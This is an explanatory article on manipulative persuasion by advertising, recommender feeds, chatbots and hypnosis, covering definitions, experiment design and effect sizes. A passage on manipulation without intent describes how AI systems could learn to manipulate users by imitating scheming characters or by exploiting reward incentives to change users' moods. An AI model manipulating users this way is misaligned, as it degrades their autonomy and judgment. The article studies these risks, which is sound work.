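# Manipulative persuasion by advertising, propaganda, hypnosis and AI systems: techniques, evidence, harms and law

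## Kinds of influence and how their effects are measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, without force. Examples include a lawyer's closing speech, a toothpaste advertisement, a sermon and a government leaflet about vaccines. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or corrupts the listener's reasoning, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Critics have long suspected advertisers, propagandists and hypnotists of manipulating people. In this century they have also come to suspect recommender systems, which choose what people see online, and language models, which talk with people through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Advertisers worldwide spent more than $700 billion in 2021, according to *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI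 systems.

A woman who has slept badly for months passes a billboard for a sleeping pill on her way to work. At lunch she sees a video near the top of her social media feed in which a stranger praises the same pill. In the evening she asks a chatbot what to do about insomnia, and it recommends the pill. When she mentions side effects, it responds to that concern.

### Coercion, nudges and deception

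Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. A nurse who holds a woman down and injects a sedative coerces her physically. An employer who tells her to take a pill or lose her job coerces her with a threat, because she swallows it only to avoid a harm. A half-price voucher for the pill is an offer, since it leaves her better off if she accepts and no worse off if she refuses. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline used for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a man every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the man performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick counted it as a threat because the man himself would prefer the course of events that morality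 requires. Other philosophers think some offers also coerce, when refusal would leave a person with an unacceptable outcome. Billboards, feeds and chatbots rarely coerce in any of these ways, because people can walk past, scroll on or close the window without being penalized.

Nudges are a milder form of influence. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, uses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's standard definition of a nudge as a way of presenting options that predictably alters behaviour without removing any of the options or changing their costs much. Examples include a cafeteria putting healthy food at eye level and a country counting everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. Placing food at eye level gives no information about nutrition and forces nobody to eat it, so it is neither an argument nor coercion. An online pharmacy could nudge the woman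 by ticking the box for monthly refills in advance. Wording can also be a nudge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% survive an operation, rather than the equally true fact that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. Whether the surgeon has manipulated them is still disputed.

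Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. It doesn't require a false statement. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a person can deceive by wearing a police uniform, packing a bag to fool a thief, or keeping quiet. The attempt must succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. The billboard's designers may deceive the woman by showing an actor in a white coat. The chatbot's operator may deceive her using only true statements about the pill, if the operator hides the manufacturer's payment and she believes the advice is impartial.

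The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to software. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's conversational language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended to convince him of that. *Artificial Influence*, which recounts the case, therefore leaves out intention and defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. This definition is broader than ordinary usage, but it includes effects that nobody planned.

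### What recommender systems and language models do

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees. On social media it largely determines whose posts reach whom, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The system first gathers candidate posts. On X, these come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from posts that machine learning selects from the rest of the platform, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), which reports on code the company published that January. The system then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post, and how long they will look at it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. *Recommended Selves* (2026) likens this to actuarial work, because the estimates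 rest largely on what similar users did before. Companies tune their feeds for long sessions and frequent return visits because they sell that attention to advertisers, according to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The pill video can thus reach the woman without anyone having singled her out. She lingered on two clips about insomnia, and other people who lingered on those clips had watched the pill video to the end, so its total went up. The system influenced her through what it showed her and what it left out, without making any argument.

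A language model is an AI system trained to produce text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. During pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes, typically in predicting the next word. During post-training, developers refine the model, in part by collecting people's judgments of its answers and rewarding the kinds they prefer. A company then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web search and a system prompt (standing instructions that users usually do not see). Influence can enter at any of these stages. The training text may be full of enthusiastic reviews of the pill. The people who judged the answers may have liked confident ones. The system prompt may include an instruction to mention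 a sponsor, and many companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations. The woman sees only a fluent recommendation, and she can tell little from its wording about where it came from.

### Five features on which channels differ

One feature is whether the person knows who is behind the message. The psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues argued in 1953 that a speaker's trustworthiness and perceived intentions affect how well a message works, and a listener can hardly judge the intentions of a source she cannot identify. Another is whether the message fits the person. A company cannot film a separate celebrity endorsement for every customer, but a chatbot can tailor its pitch to each one. Marketers use the term microtargeting for using data about a small group or a single person to choose or write messages for them.

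Kinds of influence also differ in whether the message adapts to a person's responses and whether the person can answer back. Either can occur without the other. A feed adapts to a user's clicks, but the user cannot argue with it, while a telephone seller reading from a script hears objections without changing the message. Answering back gives the listener some protection because she can ask for evidence, but she also reveals her objections to the persuader.

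Forms of influence also differ in the cost of each contact. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or about $3.63 each. The computing for each conversation cost only about five cents, roughly what political campaigns paid to show one unskippable YouTube advertisement during the 2024 election. Recruiting a person therefore cost some seventy times as much as running the conversation. The woman with insomnia opened the chatbot herself, so whoever steers its answers pays nothing to recruit her.

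| | Billboard | Ranked feed | Chatbot | Doorstep canvasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source visible | Yes | The poster is, the reasons for the ranking are not | The company is, its instructions often are not | Usually |
| Fitted to the person | No | By selection | In its wording | In the wording |
| Adapts to replies | No | To clicks and viewing time | To each message | To each remark |
| Person can answer back | No | Only to other users | Yes | Yes |
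| Cost per contact | Low | Very low | Cents, or dollars if someone must recruit the user | High, since it takes a person's time |

### How researchers measure an effect

The maker of the pill could test whether the chatbot's advice changes people's minds by running a randomized experiment. A computer randomly assigns some people to talk to the persuasive chatbot and others to a control group, which gets something else. With enough people, the groups will be alike in nearly everything except the treatment, so a difference between them too large to be explained by chance is the treatment's effect. Comparing people's views before and after the conversation, without a control group, is less reliable because a news story or a run of bad nights might have changed those views anyway. Asking users how convincing they found the chatbot is less reliable still, since perceived persuasiveness rarely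 correlates with actual changes of mind, as Chen and colleagues note.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people to four conditions: a video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, a chatbot that argued for it while identifying itself as an AI, a chatbot that did so while posing as a human, and a placebo video on another topic. They asked for participants' opinions immediately afterwards and again five weeks later to see how much of any change persisted, but only 3,412 people completed the follow-up. Such dropout can distort the results. If the people who found the chatbot irritating don't return, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was, so careful researchers check whether dropout differs between the groups.

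That was a survey experiment, in which researchers put the message into a questionnaire. A field experiment delivers the message in ordinary life, or something close to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) combined the two. The researchers built a chatbot app and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version and then, in the closing survey, had a single conversation openly devoted to changing their minds. The setting was still somewhat artificial, because the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, though not to talk about basic income.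 Of the people with the persuasive version, 40% never encountered a mention of it. The researchers included those people when they calculated the average effect. This is called an intent-to-treat estimate, meaning the effect on everyone the persuader tried to reach, including those the message missed.

Researchers also have to choose what to measure. The woman may tick "agree" beside "I would try this pill" and never buy it, or buy it and give up after three nights. Hovland's group defined an opinion as the answer a person usually gives to a question, and an attitude as an inclination to approach or avoid something. They warned that people can look persuaded without any lasting change in what they do. Bengio and colleagues observe that experiments on AI persuasion generally record how far people say they agree with a statement. Purchases and votes would be better evidence, but they are harder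 to collect.

### From raw answers to an effect size

In a hypothetical survey experiment, 1,000 people talk with a chatbot that recommends a pill, and another 1,000 talk with one that discusses gardening. All of them then rate the statement "I would try this pill" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Gardening chat (control) | Pill chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 |
| 2 | 250 | 200 |
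| 3 | 250 | 250 |
| 4 | 200 | 250 |
| 5 | 100 | 150 |

The simplest summary counts a 4 or a 5 as yes and everything else as no. In the control group, 300 of 1,000 people say yes, or 30%. After the pill chat, 400 do, or 40%. The effect is the difference, 10 percentage points. A press release could also describe it as a 33% increase, since 40 is a third more than 30. Repeating the experiment would give a slightly different figure by chance, and the 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 14 points.

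The other summary uses the whole scale. The average answer is 2.75 in the control group and 3.05 after the pill chat, a difference of 0.30 scale points. To compare this with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average. The control group's standard deviation is 1.26, so the effect is 0.30 divided by 1.26, or 0.24 standard deviations. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of this size would raise IQ by about three and a half points.

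No fixed rate converts standard deviations into percentage points. Suppose the pill chat had moved the 200 people who strongly disagreed to "disagree" and 100 people from "agree" to "strongly agree", and had changed no one else's answer. The average would again rise by 0.30 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, but the share saying yes would not change. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved answers by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 scale points. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shift was 21 percentage points.

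### From paid listeners to a population

Political scientists distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. A survey experiment pays participants to receive the message, so it measures only acceptance. Suppose a million adults use the chatbot, and over some months 5% of them, or 50,000 people, bring up sleep in a way that lets it recommend the pill. If the 10-point effect holds for them, 5,000 more people would try the pill, which is half a percentage point of the million. If half the effect fades before they reach a pharmacy, 2,500 remain, or a quarter of a point. A 10-point effect in a sound experiment can therefore mean very little change in the population. The manufacturer might still be delighted, because at five cents of computing per conversation, each of those 2,500 people cost it a dollar.

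Both the 5% and the assumption that people who talk unprompted respond like people paid to pay attention are made up. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the range was 1% to 60%, which suggests that even specialists are largely guessing. Velez and colleagues measured the gap for chatbots by running both designs on the same issue. The single open conversation shifted attitudes about ten times as far as the eight weeks of covert argument.

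Published averages can also run high because studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished. This is well documented for nudges. Dung describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) of over 200 studies that put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Its own correction for missing studies lowered this to 0.31, and critics argued that a proper correction would leave little or nothing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by obtaining all 126 trials that two large American "nudge units" had run, whether or not the nudges had worked. In these trials, which had about 10,000 participants on average, nudges changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, which had 484 participants on average, the change was 8.7 points.

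## What makes influence manipulative

An experiment might find that a chatbot raised the share of people willing to try a sleeping pill by ten percentage points. The figure could be the same whether the chatbot summarized clinical trials or scared people with stories about insomnia and heart disease. Whether it manipulated anyone depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute. Four accounts of manipulation recur in writing about AI.

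### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. The target either doesn't notice the influence or couldn't easily notice it, because it defeats assumptions that people normally rely on. Manipulators usually do this by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, such as a low mood or a tendency to copy friends. They must intend the influence to stay hidden, and it must affect the target. The paper uses the looser term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they do.

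Susser and colleagues' best case involves a man who loves martinis, worries about his weight and plans an evening of drinking that he knows he should skip. His friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is sure to see them, and he stays sober. The decision was a good one by his own standards, but he would feel tricked if he learned of the plan. If other friends had paraded martinis in front of him instead, he would have known what they were doing and could have taken it into account. Susser and colleagues conclude that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated him.

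Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who thinks New York is dangerous and keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She cancels her trip, knowing what he was doing. Susser and colleagues reply that if she could not resist, he coerced her, and if she could, he persuaded her with bad reasons. Few people would describe the father in either way. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt. If manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating when the buyer sees through him, though he has done nothing differently. The definition also gives governments a reason to train the public to spot tricks instead of regulating the people who use them.

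Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this means that the influence produces behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. The clearest case would be a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that worked as well as popular legend has it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the strict reading excludes almost everything people ordinarily call manipulation, since someone whose friends nag or belittle her can still think about what to do. A looser reading counts any non-rational influence. This includes far too much, even dressing up for a job interview, because one day's clothes are poor evidence of what an applicant is like at work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a middle position: an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that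 "sufficiently" brings in a moral judgment. Sunstein thinks it can be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. But if the trick is justified, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it ought to have, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. These standards are the influencer's own, so someone who passes on a falsehood he believes is not manipulating anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant of recent attempts to clarify the concept. The definition fits Shakespeare's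 Iago very well, since he gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy he knows to be unwarranted.

Noggle's original account fits a teenager nagging for a phone less well, because the parent who gives in may have no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. Noggle revised the account in 2020, mainly to deal with cases of pressure like this one. In the revised version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and yielding to pressure against one's better judgment counts as a mistake. That covers some nagging, but a parent who decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone may not be acting against her better judgment.

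Klenk proposes that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. On this account, a person manipulates someone if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons she may have for doing so. He need not want to mislead her. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a website owner who lets software test several page designs and automatically install the most effective one. That page may contain a dark pattern, an interface that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make. The owner did not set out to trick customers, but did not care how the page got its results.

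The weakness of this account is its breadth. Parents often get small children to do things by whatever works, and Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but says it is often permissible. The job applicant also seems to count as manipulative if he chose the suit simply because suits impress interviewers. A definition that covers him can still be useful, but calling someone manipulative in this sense is not much of a criticism.

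### Five test cases

A charity's letter shows a hungry child and tells readers that they spent more on coffee last week than it costs to feed her for a month. A cigarette packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung. A man who plainly wants a favour from his manager praises everything she does. A chatbot lists twenty true findings in favour of a sleeping pill and omits the five against it. A social media feed promotes posts that make people angry, because angry people click more.

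Susser and colleagues say whether health warnings and guilt trips are manipulative, and Klenk does the same for feeds designed to capture attention. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason (loose reading) | Faulty mental state | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-laden charity letter | No | Yes | Yes, if the writer thinks the guilt is excessive | Yes, if the writer wanted whatever wording raises most |
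| Graphic health warning | No | Yes | No, if officials think the fear fits the danger | No, if officials chose the picture to show the danger |
| Open flatterer | No | Yes | Yes, if he thinks the praise is undeserved | Yes, if he would say anything that worked |
| One-sided true facts | Yes, if the operator conceals the slant | No | Yes, if the operator knows the overall picture is false | Yes, if any effective text would have done |
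| Anger-promoting feed | Only if someone meant to hide the influence | Yes | Only if someone meant to cause unwarranted anger | Yes |

The strict reading of "bypassing reason" clears all five, because in each case people can still think about what they see.

The health warning produces the least disagreement. Smokers can guess why the picture of a lung is on the packet and roughly how it works, and their fear is reasonable. The loose reading counts the warning as manipulative, which most philosophers treat as a mark against that reading. Susser and colleagues point out, though, that the verdict would change if it emerged that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the same pictures so that smokers would take up drinking.

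An account of manipulation based on bypassing reason does not cover one-sided facts, because every item on the chatbot's list invites the reader to think. True statements can still mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes. A defence lawyer leaves out just as much as the pill chatbot, but the jury knows whose side the lawyer is on. To judge the chatbot, an investigator would need more than the transcript. They would need to know what the chatbot omitted, what the user took it to be and why the operator set it up that way.

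The accounts conflict most over social media feeds. Klenk imagines a moderate Republican who knows that Twitter's algorithm favours emotional posts and that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but who still comes away more resentful of the left. If manipulation has to be hidden, nobody has manipulated her, and a platform could answer the charge by explaining its ranking clearly to all its users. If manipulation is indifference to reasons, that explanation would not answer the charge, and the platform would have to change what its system is designed to achieve.

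AI researchers mostly use versions of the hidden-influence account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. These definitions fit a chatbot with a secret sponsor better than one that openly flatters its users.

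Some researchers respond by combining the accounts, so that any one of trickery, pressure or bypassing reason is enough for manipulation. Klenk objects that a combined definition repeats the false positives of each account, and that no single remedy will work for everything it covers. For example, a disclaimer may undo a hidden influence but does nothing about pressure. Other philosophers doubt that any definition will succeed. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, none of them necessary, so cases range gradually from clear manipulation to ordinary influence. Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes people should identify the feature that bothers them and ask whether it is objectionable. That is sensible advice for anyone assessing a chatbot, because the verdicts above often depend on unstated details.

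### Manipulation without intent

Several of these definitions mention what the manipulator intends, which suggests an argument that software cannot manipulate anyone:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention, for example to hide an influence or to mislead.
2. An intention is a mental state directed at something, as the wish to sell a pill is directed at selling the pill.
3. Recommender systems and language models have no mental states.
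4. Therefore, recommender systems and language models cannot manipulate anyone.

Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation requires intent. They argue that people know many unnoticed causes affect them, but do not expect someone to be meddling with their decisions on purpose. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) discusses whether language models are agents and, following John Searle, adopts the old philosophical idea that mental states are directed at something.

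The simplest reply is that the intention can belong to whoever deploys the software. If the pill's manufacturer instructs a chatbot to dwell on the dangers of insomnia, the manufacturer manipulates people through the chatbot, much as it might through a leaflet. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes this point and adds that foreseeable harm might be enough, as in the law of negligence. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly argues that a human manipulator need only want a result and be reckless about how to get it. On that view, a company that tells its software to increase sales and never checks how it does so would probably count as manipulative. This reply doesn't refute the argument's conclusion, since it blames the company and not the software. It is also harder to apply when a system behaves in ways that its designers neither wanted nor could have foreseen.

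Carroll and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could learn to manipulate people. Language models learn from human writing, including novels full of scheming characters, and may imitate those characters. Training on feedback could also teach manipulation, because manipulative behaviour may get a system more clicks, viewing time or approval. For example, if raters prefer confident answers even when they are wrong, training strengthens the confident tone even though nobody asked for it.

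Researchers can represent such incentives in a causal diagram. Let *s* stand for a user's present state, including moods and preferences, *a* for the post the system shows, and *r* for the reward it receives, such as a click. The post affects the user's next state, *s′*, which in turn affects the next reward, *r′*. The system then has an incentive to influence the user if a path runs from its action to its reward through the user's state:

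*a* → *s′* → *r′*

A system that maximizes total clicks over many days can gain by making the user easier to engage later. This doesn't help a system that maximizes only the present click, though such a system may still learn that angry posts get clicks. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have considered switching to long-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait, but that a longer horizon gives a system more room to change its users and makes those changes harder to detect.

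An incentive doesn't guarantee that a system will learn to act on it, and the evidence that real systems have done so is only suggestive. Angry posts and clickbait have spread on social media, and platforms have had to push them down the rankings. The angry posts may have spread because ranking systems learned to exploit anger, but, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, people may simply like writing and sharing them. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies keep their systems private and have good reason not to publicize a finding of manipulation.

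Even if a system has learned such behaviour, a defender of the argument can say that it did so without intending anything. Some computer scientists therefore define intention by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test by Ward and colleagues: a system intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, another action would suit the system just as well. Suppose users were certain to become angry whatever the feed showed them. If gardening videos would then suit the system as well as angry posts, the test implies that it had promoted those posts in order to make users angry. The test requires no mental states, so accepting it means rejecting the argument's second premise. It is difficult to apply because nobody can easily determine what a large model would do in imagined circumstances, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.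 Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system does not reduce its designers' responsibility.

Other definitions leave out intention altogether. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Klenk likewise suggests reading indifference in terms of function. On this reading, a "watch next video" prompt is manipulative whatever its designers intended, because its function is to keep people watching and doesn't include showing them reasons to watch.

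If manipulation doesn't require intention, a system that tries out actions at random could count as manipulative when it happens to do something covert and harmful, which Carroll and colleagues think is odd. But people already apply the word to humans who have no clear intention. Small children can be manipulative before they can make elaborate plans. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives her neglectful relatives many extravagant gifts, which make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. If she manipulates them, the argument's first premise is false, at least if it requires a conscious intention. Philosophers who want to keep the premise can say that software exerts a "manipulation-like" influence, but then the dispute is largely about a word.

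### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, whatever she ends up believing or doing. Outcome harm is the damage that results from what she comes to believe or do. A chatbot that frightens a woman into taking a pill that cures her insomnia causes process harm without outcome harm. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder.

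The distinction affects what regulators and testers look for. Developers have mostly tried to prevent bad outcomes, for instance by banning content that encourages self-harm. This works when nearly everyone agrees that the result is bad, but less well for advice to count calories, which may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Testers can observe how a model behaves before its release, but not its effects on real users. The passage of the European Union's AI Act quoted in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) covers techniques with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely to. A regulator applying that rule needs evidence of actual or likely harm, so a count of manipulative messages would not be enough.

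*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind experiments that measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) as a proxy for process harm, and how much people's beliefs and actions change (efficacy) as a proxy for outcome harm.

Manipulative tactics and changes of belief are both imperfect stand-ins for manipulation. The tactics are hard to count because they often can't be identified from the words alone. As Klenk notes, "you promised to give it to me!" could be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Changes of belief are easier to count, but people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because it cannot separate the effect of manipulative tactics from that of ordinary persuasion.

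El-Sayed and colleagues also argue for focusing on process because people agree more about the wrongness of manipulation than about which outcomes are bad. That is probably true of manipulation in general, but there is less agreement than there seems to be, since the leading definitions differ on whether a charity letter is manipulative. Their stronger argument is that manipulation leads to bad outcomes because it impairs people's judgment, which makes them less likely to choose what is good for them. If so, reducing manipulation would prevent many harms that nobody could have listed in advance.

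### When manipulation is justified

Philosophers seldom hold that manipulation is always wrong. A more common view is that it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, which stronger reasons can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Almost anyone would approve, but the *pro tanto* view explains why the interrogator should still ask honestly first, if asking would work.

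In a harder case, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, but here it helps a woman carry out her own choice. One response is that the friend undermined her autonomy briefly but protected it in the long run. Still, an honest way of helping her would have been better.

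Sarah Buss denies that manipulation generally destroys autonomy, since the target still makes her own choice, and notes that courtship often involves manipulation people would not want to give up. Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because it includes small kindnesses such as calming someone's insecurities or smoothing over an awkward moment. These arguments depend partly on defining manipulation broadly, but they show that a rule against every non-rational influence would forbid much that people value. One objection is that someone acting on false beliefs still chooses for herself but is less able to get what she wants, which is also a loss of autonomy.

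Consent also matters. People pay for weight-loss programmes and coaching because they want someone to push them, and a system that chooses maths exercises for a student would be useless if it couldn't change what the student believes. Carroll and colleagues hold that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The remark may be part of a service she wants if she chose a strict mode and can turn it off, but she hasn't agreed to it if the company added it because ashamed users renew their subscriptions.

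## Suggestion: hypnosis and subliminal messages

People who pay a hypnotist agree to be influenced without being given reasons. A hypnotist treating a woman for insomnia would tell her that her eyelids are getting heavier, without arguing that they are, and if the treatment worked she would feel them close without trying to close them. A suggestion is a statement or cue that makes an experience or action seem to happen by itself. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the strongest evidence for hypnosis as a treatment concerns pain. People also use "hypnotic" as an accusation against advertisements, demagogues and now chatbots, which assumes that hypnosis gives one person control over another.

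### What a hypnotist does

At the start of a hypnosis session, the hypnotist explains the procedure and the client consents. He then asks her to fix her attention, often on his voice or her own breathing. The induction follows, usually a few minutes of talk inviting her to relax and become absorbed in his words. Many hypnotists deepen the effect with imagery, such as the Cleveland Clinic's example of walking slowly down a staircase. The hypnotist then makes the suggestions the client came for and finally guides her back to ordinary alertness.

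Hypnotists often test whether a client is responding before they go on. In the experiment reported in *Hypnotic safety suggestions reduce cortisol awakening response and morning heart rate*, trained medical students told each participant that a heavy weight lay in their right hand. If the hand sank, the participant had passed. The student then asked the participant to imagine a safe place, open their eyes and write the letter S on a piece of paper. The student suggested that folding the paper and pocketing it would bring back the feeling of safety. The session took about half an hour. A test like this may also persuade the client, since someone who has just felt their hand sink has a reason to expect the next suggestion to work.

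### How suggestible people are

The most widely used test of suggestibility, the Harvard Group Scale, takes about an hour. Participants hear a hypnotic induction and then twelve suggestions, for example that their arm is too stiff to bend, that a fly is bothering them, or that they will forget the session. Afterwards they mark in a booklet which suggestions they followed. *The influence of experience and modality of presentation (online vs. offline)* reports a correlation of 0.58 between the scores of a Polish sample tested twice, eight weeks apart, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Suggestibility is therefore fairly stable, but the test measures it imprecisely.

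The usual estimate is that 10 to 15% of people are highly suggestible. Striking effects such as hallucinations mostly occur in this group. Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, pooled 2,529 results from 21 studies and found that the share depends heavily on who takes the test. In the 15 studies that used the full scale, mostly with students, 31% of participants were highly suggestible, with a range of 17% to 48% between studies. Four other studies gave a five-item version to surgical patients and volunteers with no connection to hypnosis. On average, 16% scored high and 37% responded to none of the items. At a hypnosis meeting, 56% scored high on the same short test. Some of the gap between students and patients may come from the different tests, but results from people who seek out hypnosis clearly overstate its effect on everyone else.

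### Trance or expectation

One explanation of hypnosis is that the induction produces an altered state of consciousness, in which people carry out suggestions without their usual monitoring of what they are doing. Highly suggestible people who are told their arm will rise do report that it rose by itself. *Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025), a review comparing hypnosis with language models, cites brain-imaging studies that found less activity during hypnosis in a region that helps detect errors and conflicts. It also acknowledges that highly suggestible people sometimes show more activity there.

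The rival explanation is that people respond because they expect to and because they take on the role of a hypnotized person. *Exploring the Role of Conscious and Unconscious Processes in Hypnosis* attributes a version of this view to the psychologist Nicholas Spanos, who thought that subjects choose to take part, narrow their attention and absorb themselves in what the hypnotist describes. Subjects need not be faking, because someone who concentrates on the idea of a numb hand may really feel less in it. The idea that belief produces the response is older than the word "hypnosis". In the eighteenth century, Franz Anton Mesmer claimed to heal people by passing a magnetic fluid into them. A team led by Benjamin Franklin tested the claim on patients who did not know whether they were receiving the fluid, and found that they responded when they believed they were.

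If expectation is enough to hypnotize people, any procedure they believe to be hypnosis should work. *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?* (Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 46 people who knew little about hypnosis. Each listened to four six-minute recordings. Two contained conventional inductions and two were placebos, one of them based on white noise. In each pair, a computer randomly chose which recording to describe as effective hypnosis and which as a control procedure that could not hypnotize anyone. Participants then rated how deeply hypnotized they had felt, from 0 to 10.

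| Recording | Described as hypnosis | Described as control |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation induction | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| White noise | 5.4 | 3.4 |

White noise described as hypnosis thus scored higher than a real induction described as a control. The content of the recordings still mattered somewhat. After Kekecs and colleagues adjusted for the description and for people's expectations, the conventional inductions scored about a point higher than the placebos, mainly because the other placebo scored poorly. Even that difference disappeared when they looked only at trials in which the deception had apparently worked. Measurements of the brain's electrical activity showed no clear effect of either the description or the procedure.

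These results favour expectation, but the experiment measured only the feeling of being hypnotized, not responses to suggestions. Other research indicates that an induction makes people only modestly more suggestible, and that suggestions can alter perception without one. *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* describes the underlying ability as one that people may use in many settings, for instance to distance themselves from pain. Clinical researchers now use the name "hypnosis" itself as a placebo. In *Self-Administered Hypnosis vs Sham Hypnosis for Hot Flashes*, a 2025 trial, the comparison group listened to white noise that the researchers called hypnosis.

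### Can hypnosis make people act against their will?

In 1939 the psychologist Lloyd Rowland reported that hypnotized people would reach for a live rattlesnake and throw sulphuric acid at an assistant. P. C. Young obtained similar results in 1952 with seven of eight hypnotized people. People who were awake generally refused, so both researchers concluded that hypnosis had caused the behaviour. But neither had put the same pressure on the awake people.

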